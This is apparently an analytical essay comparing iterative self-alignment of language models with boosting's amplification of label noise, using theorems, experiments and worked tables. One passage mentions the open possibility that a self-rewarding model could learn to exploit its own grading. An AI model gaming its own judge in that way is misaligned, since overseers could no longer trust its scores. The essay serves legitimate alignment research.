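# Whether iterative self-alignment amplifies rare errors the way boosting amplifies label noise

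## The training loop, boosting and the question

Iterative self-alignment methods train a language model on text it has produced. In each round, the model answers prompts, a judge accepts, rejects or ranks the answers, and further training (finetuning) moves the model toward the answers the judge favored. The updated model then starts the next round. Boosting is an older machine learning method that trains a series of crude classifiers, each concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and combines them into one accurate classifier.

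A known weakness of boosting is that it gives more and more weight to mislabeled training examples, because the classifiers keep getting them wrong. A self-aligning model also learns in each round from material that contains some mistakes, and a judge that accepts a false or harmful answer has in effect mislabeled it. Whether these mistakes grow over the rounds, as they do in boosting, depends on details of both procedures.

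### One round of self-alignment

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define the wider field by two properties: the loop runs without continuing human annotation, and each round builds on the results of earlier ones. The term "self-improvement" still applies when the judge is a second model or a test suite that runs the model's code, rather than the model itself, as long as the judge works automatically once the loop is running.

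Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) give an early and much-copied example in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They started with Meta's Llama 2 70B, without finetuning, and called it M0. They then finetuned it on 3,200 human-written instructions and replies, plus 1,630 examples of how to grade a reply, to produce M1, the starting point for the loop.

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts in the style of the human-written ones.
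2. M1 produced four answers to each prompt. A language model draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield four different answers.
3. M1 then graded its own answers from 0 to 5 on qualities such as relevance and clarity. Because the grades varied from one attempt to the next, it graded each answer three times and the researchers took the mean.
4. The best and worst answers to a prompt formed a pair, unless their grades were equal. Training on 3,964 such pairs turned M1 into M2.

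M2 went through the same steps and yielded 6,942 pairs, and training on them produced M3. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 as the judge, M1 beat the reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, 9.94% of the time and M3 beat it 20.44% of the time. The model's grading also improved slightly. M1 ordered two answers the same way humans did in 78.7% of cases and M3 did so in 81.7%, so M3 still disagreed with humans on nearly one pair in five.

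Later methods change parts of this design. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a successor that also trains the model's judging, using a further judge to compare its verdicts, and notes that many such methods still depend on human-written prompts or a supervised start. In *ITERALIGN*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024) used outside models for the judging. GPT-3.5 picked out bad replies to hostile prompts, GPT-4 wrote principles based on them, and the model revised its replies under those principles before finetuning on the revisions. The idea is older than language models. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues review the classifier version in *Self-Training*. A classifier learns from a few labeled examples, labels the unlabeled ones it is most confident about, and trains again on both. That literature uses the term "snowball effect" for wrong self-assigned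 labels that lead to more wrong labels.

What happens to an error depends partly on how the training step uses the judge's verdict. Yang and colleagues sort the methods by the form the verdict takes:

- **Finetuning on accepted outputs.** The judge keeps some answers and discards the rest, and the model learns to imitate what remains. STaR, a method from 2022, keeps the chains of reasoning that end in the correct answer.
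- **Preference training on pairs.** The judge ranks answers, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The usual technique is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Yuan and colleagues used.
- **Reinforcement learning on scores.** The judge gives each answer a number, and training shifts probability toward answers with high numbers.

The first method drops a harmful answer from the training data when the judge rejects it, while preference training keeps it as an example of what to avoid. The judge's mistakes also affect the two methods differently. If the judge ranks a false answer above a true one, preference training pushes the model toward the false answer and away from the true one in the same step.

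### Boosting, labels and margins

A classifier learns to sort items into classes from examples that each come with an answer, called a label. In *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning*, Schapire (2002) illustrates this with a spam filter that learns from emails labeled "spam" or "not spam." A rule that marks every email containing "buy now" as spam will miss most spam, but it does better than guessing. Such rules are easy to find, but a single highly accurate rule is hard to find. In *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1999) compare this to a gambler whose expert friend cannot explain how to pick winning horses in general but can always offer a rule of thumb for a particular set of races.

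Boosting collects one of these rules of thumb per round. Each training example has a weight that sets how much it counts in that round's training, and all weights start equal. After each round, the algorithm raises the weights of the examples the newest classifier got wrong and lowers the weights of those it got right, so that the next round's training focuses on the errors. The final prediction is a vote of all the classifiers, in which the more accurate ones count more.

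The margin of an example is the share of the vote that agrees with its label minus the share that disagrees. If classifiers holding 70% of the vote classify an email as spam, and its label is "spam," the margin is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the label were "not spam," the margin would be −0.4. A negative margin means that either the vote or the label is wrong, and boosting cannot distinguish between the two cases. For a language model, the corresponding quantity is how strongly the model favors the answer treated as correct in the training data.

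Label noise means wrong labels in training data. The noise is random if the mistakes don't depend on the content, as when a tired clerk misfiles one email in fifty, and systematic if they do, as when the clerk files every newsletter as spam. Systematic noise forms a pattern that a classifier can learn. Freund and Schapire noticed that the examples that boosting weights most heavily are often mislabeled or ambiguous. They considered this useful for finding outliers, but added that emphasizing hard examples can hurt accuracy when there are many outliers.

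In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) study the connection between boosting and self-alignment, which they call largely unexamined, and focus on the benefits of boosting. Their procedure keeps a model's correct answers as training data and sends the prompts it gets wrong to an outside source of answers, much as boosting gives more weight to hard examples. They prove that the model comes to answer nearly every prompt correctly, even if the outside source is right only a small fixed fraction of the time. But the proof assumes a quality check that never accepts a bad answer, so the model's own answers add no label noise. The worry about rare errors concerns judges that sometimes accept bad answers.

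### Three meanings of "amplify"

People who say that training amplifies an error may mean that a wrong example gets more weight in training, which is what the term means in boosting. They may also mean that the error makes up a larger share of the model's outputs from one round to the next, or that an error learned on some prompts begins to appear in answers to others.

Extra weight, a rise in share and spread do not always occur together. A boosting run may give one mislabeled email fifty times the weight of its neighbors while the final vote still classifies that email, and others like it, sensibly. A self-alignment loop that counts every accepted answer equally gives no example extra weight, but errors will still take up a larger share of the training data if the judge accepts them at a higher rate than good answers. Below, "amplification" refers only to the rise in share, not to extra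 weight or spread.

How experimenters measure the rise affects what they can detect. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained models repeatedly on their own outputs and had another model score the replies from 1 to 100 for traits such as sycophancy. They counted a run as amplifying if, at any point from the fourth cycle on, the score was at least 15 points above that of the model they had first seeded with the trait. The threshold keeps ordinary variation between runs from being counted as growth. But such a score combines how often a trait appears with how strongly it appears, and a severe error that occurs in one reply in a thousand would hardly change it. They also cite earlier findings that finetuning on narrow data can change a model's behavior broadly, which is spread in the sense above. An error could spread this way without becoming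 more common on the prompts where it began.

### Two meanings of "rare"

An error can be rare within a prompt or rare across prompts. If a model gives a harmful reply to a certain request once in 1,000 samples, the error is rare within that prompt. If the model gives the same false date every time someone asks when a certain treaty was signed, but makes no such mistake on 999 other questions, the error is rare across prompts, even though it is the model's usual answer to that question.

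If each of 1,000 prompts carried the one-in-1,000 risk of the first example, both errors would have the same average rate of 0.1%, but the effect of a self-alignment round on them would differ. With four samples per prompt, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the harmful reply would appear on about four of the 1,000 prompts, nearly always beside three harmless replies that a competent judge could prefer. The false date would appear in all four samples for its one prompt, so no ranking of them could select the right date.

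Both kinds occur in real models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Safety training had made harmful replies to most of these requests unlikely but not impossible.

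In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 further samples for each question that a model had answered wrongly. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 repeated the wrong answer in substance. As models grew larger, errors that varied from sample to sample became much less frequent, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. This matters because several self-improvement methods judge correctness by a majority vote among the model's own answers. Such a vote will usually reject a wrong answer that appears once in 1,000 samples, but it will approve one that appears every time.

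Models that write out their reasoning before answering seem to have moved further toward the second pattern. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights the same. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the probability that two wrong answers from the 32-billion-parameter model to the same problem matched was 0.297 without reasoning and 0.487 with it. This probability rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the fraction of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 0.369 to 0.136 on average.

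### The question, and why averages can hide the answer

Does repeated self-alignment raise the share of rare errors in a model's outputs, as boosting raises the weight of mislabeled examples? If it does so only under some conditions, the next questions are which judges and training methods cause the increase, and whether existing remedies for label noise in boosting would stop it.

Published results do not settle whether self-alignment amplifies rare errors, because most of them are averages. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model's win rate doubled from M1 to M3. Over the same two rounds, its score on ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of science questions, fell from 57.51 to 53.13, and its average answer became more than twice as long, which may itself have raised the win rate. The researchers ran no safety evaluation and left open whether the model could learn to exploit its own grading.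 Rare harmful replies could have become more or less common while the win rate doubled.

Even a test aimed at the right error could easily miss its growth. Suppose a harmful reply goes from one in 10,000 outputs to one in 1,000. Its rate has grown tenfold, but the share of harmless outputs has fallen by only 0.09 percentage points. A test with 805 prompts and one answer to each would turn up 0.08 such replies on average before the change and 0.8 after it, so an evaluator could easily see none either time. Users would still see them, because they send far more queries than the test does. Angell and colleagues point out that at a million queries a day, even a probability of one in a million means about one harmful output daily.

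An average over prompts can hide failures on particular ones. Amin and colleagues require their outside source of answers to be right on only a fixed fraction of prompts, and it may reach that fraction by solving only the easiest ones. The average then can't show how it does on any particular hard prompt, and much of their proof turns a guarantee on the average into one that holds for nearly every prompt. A self-alignment loop can likewise improve on most prompts while one false date becomes more firmly fixed.

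Finer measurement is possible. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from an evaluation set to behaviors that never appeared in it. However, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's simulation of deployment loses resolution once events become rare enough. To follow a rare error through a self-alignment loop, an evaluator would have to make such estimates for each prompt after every round.

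## How boosting puts its weight on mislabeled examples

Freund and Schapire introduced AdaBoost, the best-studied boosting algorithm, in the 1990s. Nearly all the evidence on boosting and label noise concerns AdaBoost or its close relatives. AdaBoost sorts examples into two classes, written +1 and −1, and relies on a base learner, which is any method that can turn weighted examples into a classifier somewhat better than guessing.

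### One round of AdaBoost

All N training examples start with weight 1/N. Each round has four steps.

1. The base learner trains a new classifier on the weighted examples.
2. AdaBoost adds up the weights of the examples that this classifier gets wrong. The total is the weighted error e. Guessing would give an e of about 0.5.
3. The classifier receives a vote of a = ½ ln((1 − e)/e). An e of 0.3 earns a vote of 0.42, an e of 0.45 earns 0.10, and an e of 0.5 earns nothing.
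4. AdaBoost multiplies the weight of every missed example by exp(a) and the weight of every other example by exp(−a), then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

With rescaling included, AdaBoost's update raises the weight of each missed example by a factor of 1/(2e) and multiplies the weight of each correctly classified example by 1/(2(1 − e)). The missed examples held a share e of the total weight before the update, so they hold exactly half afterwards. The classifier just added therefore does no better than chance on the new weights, and the next one has to differ from it.

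The formula for the vote comes from a loss function, which measures how badly the ensemble fits the labels. Let F(x) be the total vote for +1 minus the total vote for −1 on example x, and let y be its label. The product m = yF(x) is the margin before division by the total vote. AdaBoost's exponential loss is the sum of exp(−m) over all the examples. Adding a classifier with vote a multiplies this sum by (1 − e)exp(−a) + e·exp(a), and the vote in step 3 is the value of a that minimizes this factor. An example's weight is its share of the total loss. Mislabeled examples gain weight because an ensemble that has learned the true pattern classifies them against their labels, which makes m negative, and exp(−m) grows rapidly as m falls below zero.

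### One wrong label among a thousand

Suppose a spam filter trains on 1,000 emails, one of which is mislabeled. Each classifier has a weighted error of 0.3 and disagrees with the wrong label because it has learned something true about spam. The mislabeled email's weight grows by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, each round.

| Rounds completed | Share of the total weight on the mislabeled email |
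|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 16.5% |
| 11 | 27.6% |
| 12 | 45.9% |

After 12 rounds, the mislabeled email weighs about 26,000 times as much as an email that every classifier got right. A classifier that missed it again would have a weighted error of at least 0.459, so the base learner can no longer miss it and keep e at 0.3. The next classifier either agrees with the wrong label or misses the email again and gets a vote of at most 0.08.

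The harm depends on the base learner. If it can only produce rules such as "contains 'buy now'," it cannot single out one email, so a rule that agrees with the wrong label will also misclassify similar emails. A learner that can apply many tests in sequence may be able to isolate the mislabeled email without misclassifying similar ones.

Rarity gives little protection against mislabeled examples, because their weight grows exponentially. If 20 of the 1,000 labels were wrong and every classifier missed all 20, their joint weight would reach 43% after six rounds. A single wrong label would need only six more rounds to reach a similar weight. Assuming a constant error of 0.3 overstates the speed, however, because later rounds concentrate on harder examples and e usually drifts toward 0.5. At a constant e of 0.45, the growth factor is 1.11, and the single mislabeled email needs 58 rounds to reach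 45%.

### Dietterich's experiments

The same concentration appears on real data. Dietterich's *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (1999) compared AdaBoost with bagging and randomization, two ways of combining classifiers that don't reweight examples. All three used C4.5, a standard program for growing decision trees, which classify an example through a series of questions about it. Bagging trains each tree on a random resample of the data, drawn with replacement. Randomization trains every tree on all the data but picks each question at random from the 20 best candidates. Bagging and randomization combined 200 trees, and AdaBoost at most 100.

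On 33 data sets without added noise, AdaBoost was significantly better than a single tree on 17 and never significantly worse. It beat bagging on eight and lost to it on one. Dietterich then chose nine of the data sets because at least two of the ensemble methods already performed differently on them, and randomly changed 5%, 10% or 20% of their labels to wrong ones. AdaBoost's record on these nine, in wins, losses and ties, was as follows.

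| Labels changed | Against a single tree | Against bagging | Against randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6–0–3 | 5–0–4 | 6–1–2 |
| 5% | 3–3–3 | 1–5–3 | 2–3–4 |
| 10% | 2–3–4 | 1–6–2 | 1–5–3 |
| 20% | 3–6–0 | 0–6–3 | 0–5–4 |

AdaBoost did better than bagging when the labels were correct, but worse when 5% of them were wrong. With 20% wrong, AdaBoost did worse than a single tree on six of the nine data sets.

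Dietterich also tracked the weights on one data set, where 560 of the 2,800 training examples (20%) had wrong labels. The mislabeled examples' share of the weight rose quickly to 50% and stayed there, so on average each counted four times as much as a correctly labeled one. Many of the individual trees had error rates near 45%, close to random guessing. Dietterich's explanation is that after a few rounds most of the heavily weighted examples are mislabeled, and a tree trained mainly on those learns little that is true. Bagging may avoid this problem because each resample leaves out about 37% of the examples, including some of the mislabeled ones, but Dietterich did not test this hypothesis.

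The win counts need careful interpretation because Dietterich changed the labels before splitting the data into training and test sets. The test labels were therefore wrong at the same rate as the training labels, and even a perfect classifier would have shown about 20% error at the highest noise level. The significance test also tends to find differences too often. Neither problem favors bagging over AdaBoost, and a lenient test is unlikely to explain a swing from 5–0 to 0–6. The lowest noise rate, though, was 5%, far higher than one error in a thousand.

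### Long and Servedio's theorem

After results like these, many researchers blamed the exponential loss and proposed losses that penalize errors less steeply. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that no loss in a broad class of convex losses removes the problem.

The class consists of convex potentials, which are smooth, convex functions of the margin m that never rise as m grows, slope downward at m = 0, and approach zero for large m. An example's weight is the steepness of the potential at its margin. Because a convex potential never flattens as m becomes more negative, an example's weight never falls as the vote disagrees more strongly with its label. AdaBoost's exp(−m) is a convex potential, and so is the logistic loss ln(1 + exp(−m)), which a booster called LogitBoost uses and which reappears in preference training.

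The theorem concerns random label noise. Take any convex potential and any noise rate η above 0 and below ½. Then there is a data set of four examples, two of them identical, with these properties:

- Some weighted vote of two fixed base classifiers labels all four examples correctly, with a positive margin γ.
- If each label flips independently with probability η, the weighted vote that minimizes the potential on the noisy data misclassifies two of the four examples, judged by their true labels.

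That is the accuracy of a coin toss. More data would not help, because the booster in the proof already trains on the full noisy distribution, where each example appears with its true and flipped labels in exact proportion to the noise rate. But the data set is constructed for a given potential and noise rate. The theorem therefore proves that every convex booster fails on some data, but not how often real data look like that.

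### How the construction works

Each of the four examples is a point (x₁, x₂) with true label +1. The first base classifier outputs x₁ and the second outputs x₂, so the combined vote is α₁x₁ + α₂x₂.

- The large-margin point lies at (1, 0).
- The puller lies at (γ, 5γ).
- Two identical penalizers lie at (γ, −γ).

The first classifier alone labels every example correctly, since every first coordinate is positive, but the vote misclassifies the penalizers if it gives the second classifier too much weight.

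This example uses AdaBoost's exponential loss, a noise rate of 10% and γ = 0.01. Without noise, the booster could raise α₁ indefinitely and drive the loss toward zero. With noise, one in ten copies of the large-margin point is wrongly labeled −1, and every increase in α₁ raises the loss on that copy. Giving the penalizers a score of 1 through the first classifier would take α₁ = 100, and the loss on the mislabeled copy would then be exp(100), a number with 44 digits. The booster therefore stops at an α₁ of about 1.1. This puts the puller and the penalizers on the correct side, but with scores near 0.01, so their loss is almost as high as it would be with scores of zero.

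The second classifier can reduce that loss without changing the score of the large-margin point, whose second coordinate is zero. Each unit of α₂ adds 0.05 to the puller's score and subtracts 0.01 from the score of each of the two penalizers. The average loss is lowest at α₁ ≈ 1.13 and α₂ ≈ 10.4, where the puller scores +0.53 and the penalizers −0.09. The loss there is 0.864, compared with 0.893 for the best vote that uses only the first classifier. The booster therefore minimizes the loss but misclassifies the penalizers, even though 90% of their copies are labeled correctly. The flipped labels that cause this error are on the large-margin point, the easiest one in the set.

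Neither early stopping nor a cap on the total size of the votes, fixed in advance, protects the booster from label noise. Long and Servedio show this for early stopping by rotating the four points so that the bad minimum lies along a single base classifier, which the booster reaches in the first round. They use a different data set for the cap. When the votes are small, all margins are close to zero, where any smooth loss is nearly a straight line, so the booster gains as much from enlarging a margin that is already positive as from correcting a mistake. It puts all its votes on one classifier and misclassifies almost half the data. The proof leaves open whether a cap chosen after seeing the data could help.

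The theorem holds however rare the noise is, but rarer noise requires a smaller γ, and how much smaller depends on the loss. For the four points above, the exponential loss misclassifies the penalizers when γ is below about 0.07 at 10% noise and below about 0.03 at 0.1% noise, so making the errors a hundred times rarer only halves the threshold. For the logistic loss, the thresholds are about 0.06 and 0.0008. The losses behave differently because they differ in how much weight they can give one example. Freund (2009) points out in *A more robust boosting algorithm* that AdaBoost's weights grow without limit as the margin becomes more negative, while those of the logistic loss never exceed 1. With capped weights, a one-in-a-thousand error can cause this kind of misclassification only when the correct rule's margin is extremely small.

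### The construction as a test problem

The proof uses base classifiers that output graded numbers. To check that the result did not depend on this, Long and Servedio built a version with 21 yes-or-no features, in which a majority of the features always gave the right label. A quarter of the examples were large-margin points, on which all 21 features agreed with the label. Another quarter were pullers, on which the first 11 features agreed and the last 10 did not. Half were penalizers, on which five of the first 11 features and six of the last 10 agreed. With 10% of the labels flipped, AdaBoost's average training error over 100 such data sets was 33%, and LogitBoost's was 30%.

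Freund ran both algorithms on the same problem and also scored them against the clean labels. AdaBoost misclassified 24.3% of examples and LogitBoost 22.6%. The errors came from the penalizers, which make up half the data. The boosters misclassified about half of them. Freund describes this as underfitting, since the boosters fail on the data they trained on. The Long–Servedio failure therefore differs from the usual account of boosting and noise, in which the ensemble memorizes wrong labels and so does badly on new data.

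The size of the correct majority matters more here than the share of wrong labels. Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014) varied both in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*. When the correct majority was 11 features to 10, AdaBoost's error on new examples, measured against true labels, was 23% at 10% noise, 23% at 20% and 24% at 30%. When they widened the majority to 13 to 8, the error fell to 2%, 6% and 12%. LogitBoost followed the same pattern and made no errors with the wider majority at 10% noise. These results are compatible with Long and Servedio's earlier theorem, which rules out a booster that tolerates a fixed noise rate on all data sets, but not one whose tolerance depends on γ.

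### Is the loss to blame, or the model?

Later papers often reduced the theorem to the claim that convex boosters fail under label noise. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, object that this leaves out the third ingredient, the kind of model the booster builds. A weighted vote of two fixed classifiers is a linear model with two adjustable weights, and changing either weight moves the scores of many points together. That is why a flipped label on the large-margin point could affect the penalizers.

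Their argument starts from the fact that losses such as the logistic loss are "proper," meaning that a model able to assign any probability to each point minimizes its expected loss by assigning the true one. In the noisy version of the four-point data, every point has the label +1 with probability 1 − η, which is more than one half, so a model that output those probabilities would classify all four points correctly. Those probabilities also minimize the convex loss, but no weighted vote of the two classifiers can produce them.

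To test these factors separately, Mansour and colleagues designed ModaBoost, a booster that uses convex losses and adds one piece per round, as AdaBoost does, but can build several kinds of model. When it builds linear models on Long and Servedio's data, it fails as the theorem predicts. With the square loss, its accuracy falls to chance within two rounds. When it builds decision trees, it reaches the best possible prediction in a single round at any noise rate below one half. Nearest-neighbor models, which classify a point by the training examples closest to it, also succeed.

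Trees avoid this problem because each leaf, the end point of a series of questions, has its own score, set only by the labels of the examples that reach it. If a fraction p of those examples are truly positive, random flips at rate η change the fraction labeled positive to η + (1 − 2η)p. At 10% noise, a leaf that is 100% positive becomes 90% positive, and one that is 20% positive becomes 26% positive. No leaf crosses 50%, and a flipped label in one leaf doesn't affect the score of another.

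Long and Servedio had seen part of this. They wrote that their proof forces the booster to choose between many errors with small losses and a few with large losses, and that a booster free to use any function could make all the losses equally small by keeping its confidence low everywhere. Mansour and colleagues attribute the failure to the combination of loss, algorithm and model, rather than to the linear model alone. They think someone who wants a linear model because it is easy to interpret may well have to give up the convex loss.

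The reply considerably narrows the usual summary. Convexity alone does not make a booster fail under random noise; the model must also be too rigid to give different points their own scores. But this result assumes training data that cover every possible input, with labels flipped in exact proportion. Real training sets often contain a single copy of each example. If that copy is mislabeled and sits alone in a leaf, its label is the leaf's majority, so the tree will repeat the mistake. Dietterich's AdaBoost combined full decision trees rather than simple linear rules, and it still did worse than bagging once 5% of the labels were wrong. A flexible model therefore removes the Long–Servedio failure but may not remove the one Dietterich measured.

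### Fitting the noise exactly

An interpolating classifier gives every training example the label it has in the data, even if that label is wrong. In *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015) argue that when flexible models are trained on finite data, exact fitting can limit the damage from a wrong label, provided that the fit changes only in a tiny region around it and the ensemble averages many such fits. They call the result "spiked-smooth", meaning mostly even with a narrow spike at each wrong label. By contrast, statisticians have traditionally expected interpolating classifiers to do badly on new examples.

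In their clearest simulation, the labels did not depend on the inputs. They drew 5,000 points in 20 dimensions and labeled 20% of them −1 at random and the rest +1, so the best rule was to answer +1 everywhere. AdaBoost, using trees up to eight splits deep, fitted all 5,000 labels. On 10,000 new points, it disagreed with the best rule on 14.33% after nine rounds, 1.75% after 100 and 0.08% after 1,000. The extra rounds nearly eliminated the effect of overfitting on new points, although on the usual account they should have made the overfitting worse.

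Averaging explains this. A run of 1,000 rounds is the sum of ten blocks of 100, and in this simulation each block alone fitted the training data perfectly. The blocks made mistakes in different places around the noisy points, so most of them canceled in the sum. Wyner and colleagues also tested points they had placed close to the −1 examples. AdaBoost's error on these points was higher but kept falling with more rounds, while a nearest-neighbor classifier got all of them wrong.

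The confinement may be weaker elsewhere than in the 20-dimensional case, where the space is so large that a random new point seldom lands near any particular training example. In a two-dimensional version with 400 points and the same noise rate, AdaBoost misclassified 13% of the area after 100 rounds. A random forest, which averages trees grown independently on resampled data, misclassified 6%.

Tree depth also affects boosting's errors. On a five-dimensional problem, after 250 rounds, boosted stumps, which are trees with a single split, disagreed with the best rule on 141 of 1,000 new points, while the deep trees disagreed on 116. These counts come from one run, but Wyner and colleagues report that the deep trees still did better when they repeated it. Making trees only slightly deeper may not help. On a different synthetic problem with 10% noise, Freund found that AdaBoost's test error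 rose from 19.3% with stumps to 21.4% with two-level trees.

Label noise had modest effects on real data. Wyner and colleagues trained on 70% of a set of 5,404 recorded vowels and flipped 100 of the training labels. AdaBoost's test error rose from 9.0% to 10.2%, and the random forest's from 9.4% to 10.0%. On five other data sets with 5% of the training labels flipped, AdaBoost's error rose by between 0.13 and 1.63 percentage points. In four of the five, it rose significantly less than a nearest-neighbor classifier's error.

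These numbers conflict with Dietterich's less than they seem to. Dietterich counted which method won, and a loss of one or two percentage points can turn a narrow lead over bagging into a defeat. On the vowel data, flipping only 100 labels reversed the order of AdaBoost and the random forest. Dietterich's AdaBoost ensembles also had at most 100 trees, while the averaging that Wyner and colleagues describe continued well beyond 100 rounds. Neither paper tested whether longer runs would have closed the gap at 20% noise, where many of the individual trees performed close to chance.

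The interpolation argument distinguishes how much weight a wrong label attracts from how far its influence reaches, which are often conflated. AdaBoost has to give a mislabeled example heavy weight before a deep tree will fit it. Once the ensemble predicts the wrong label, the example's margin becomes positive and its weight falls. If the fit is local enough, fitting the wrong label does little harm to predictions at neighboring points. An interpolating ensemble still predicts the wrong label at the mislabeled point itself, and further rounds shrink the affected region around it without correcting that prediction.

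## Whether self-finetuning treats errors as boosting does

AdaBoost concentrates on a wrong label because four conditions hold together. Self-finetuning would have to meet the same four to treat its errors the same way:

1. Training gives some examples more weight than others and changes the weights from round to round.
2. An example gains weight when the model disagrees with its label.
3. A wrong label stays the same in every round, so the disagreement lasts.
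4. The extra weight changes the final model.

The simplest loop to test is plain self-copying, in which the model samples answers to a set of prompts and trains on all of them, without a judge. A judge that accepts some errors too readily would have its own effect on error rates, but if errors grow without one, the copying must be the cause.

### The model writes its own labels

Ordinary finetuning weights answers implicitly, by how often they appear in the training data. If the model gives one answer in three of four samples and another in the fourth, the first gets three times the weight of the second. Finetuning on all the samples therefore puts the most weight on answers the model already favors, whereas AdaBoost puts the most weight on examples the ensemble gets wrong.

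A single training step looks more like boosting. Finetuning adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log probability of each training answer, and that probability depends on the scores the model gives to all possible answers. If an answer with probability p appears in the data, the step raises its score in proportion to 1 − p, so an unlikely answer's score rises more than a likely one's. If a different answer appears, the step lowers the first answer's score in proportion to p.

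On average, these pushes cancel. An error with a probability of 0.001 appears once in 1,000 samples on average, and that sample pushes its score up by 0.999 units. The other 999 samples each push it down by 0.001 units, which also adds up to 0.999. The same holds for every parameter of the model. If ∇ stands for the rate at which a quantity changes with the parameters, the average push is

E[∇ log p(y)] = Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0,

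because the probabilities of all possible answers y add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. AdaBoost has no such balance, because a mislabeled example keeps its wrong label in every round.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that, over repeated rounds of plain copying, the parameters form a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. The output probabilities also form a martingale, apart from a term that shrinks with the square of the step size. An error's expected share of the outputs therefore stays almost constant if the steps are small.

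Real training often departs from this ideal. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had the small model Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions and finetuned it on its own answers, for five rounds. Their standard recipe trained on each answer twice and used top-p sampling, which drops the least likely options each time the model generates a token (a word or part of a word). Over four rounds, the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, fell by 60%.

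Top-p sampling and repeated passes over the same answers both break the cancellation, which requires exact samples from the current model. Top-p sampling leaves out part of the distribution. After one pass over an answer, the model has already moved toward it, so a second pass trains on a sample from an earlier version of the model. The standard recipe kept 79.5% of the entropy per round, compared with 85.6% for exact sampling alone and 94.4% for a single pass alone. With both changes, entropy was 0.292 at the start and 0.296 after four rounds. That last result comes from one run on one small model, but it matches the mathematical prediction.

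The standard recipe hardly changed the model's accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions, taking it from 57.3% to 56.7%. But on the 120 questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

### How chance removes rare answers

An error's share can stay constant on average and still change in any one run. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to a certain prompt with probability 0.001. In each round it draws 1,000 replies, and the next model reproduces their frequencies exactly. The chance that the first 1,000 replies contain no harmful one is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%, and in that case no later model can produce it. The chance that it appears once is also 37%, and the chance that it appears twice is 18%. There is an 8% chance that it appears three or more times, which would at least triple its share.

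After ten rounds, the harmful reply has died out in about 84% of runs. Its average share over all runs is still 0.1%, so its share averages about 0.6% in the 16% where it survives. Researchers who studied one of those runs would see, on average, a sixfold rise and might blame the training method, although chance alone produced it. If the copying never stops, one reply eventually has all the probability. The chance that this is the harmful reply equals its starting share, so it is the only reply left in 0.1% of runs and dies out in the rest.

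*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compares self-copying to the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift, in which each generation is a random sample of the last. Without selection or mutation, one genetic variant eventually replaces all the others. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) proves that a model repeatedly retrained on a fixed number of its own samples reaches such an end state after a finite number of rounds.

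Drift is faster when each round uses fewer samples. In the Wright–Fisher model, the chance that two random samples differ is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each round, where N is the sample size. This chance takes about 690 rounds to halve with 1,000 samples, but only about two and a half with four. Self-alignment loops often draw only a few answers per prompt, which suggests fast drift, but their models also learn from other prompts and don't exactly reproduce the frequencies in such small samples. A language model also gives every possible output a nonzero probability, so an error that disappears from the training data may return later.

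Huang and colleagues prove a related result for small training steps. Sampling noise lowers the expected entropy even though the expected parameters don't change, provided that entropy is concave along each update. A single step can still raise entropy, for instance when the model samples an unlikely answer. The theorem holds even if training pushes the model away from every sample instead of toward it, because the loss of entropy comes from the randomness of the steps.

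### Sampling settings that favor the likeliest answer

Drift has no preferred direction, but the sampling temperature can give it one. A temperature T raises the probability of each option to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. With two possible answers, the odds between them go from r to r^(1/T). Temperatures below 1 therefore make the likelier answer even more likely, and the effect compounds over the rounds if each new model copies the samples exactly. At a temperature of 0.7, three errors with different starting probabilities would develop as follows.

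| Rounds completed | Error that starts at 0.1% | Error that starts at 40% | Error that starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.005% | 36% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.00008% | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | below 0.000001% | 23% | 77% |
| 5 | effectively zero | 8% | 92% |

Low-temperature copying nearly eliminates errors that are rare within a prompt, and does so much faster than drift. But if a false answer is already the most likely one for a prompt, copying makes it even more likely. Such an answer may still be rare across prompts. For example, if a model's most likely answer to one question in 1,000 is a false date, copying reinforces that date while nearly eliminating rare errors on the other 999.

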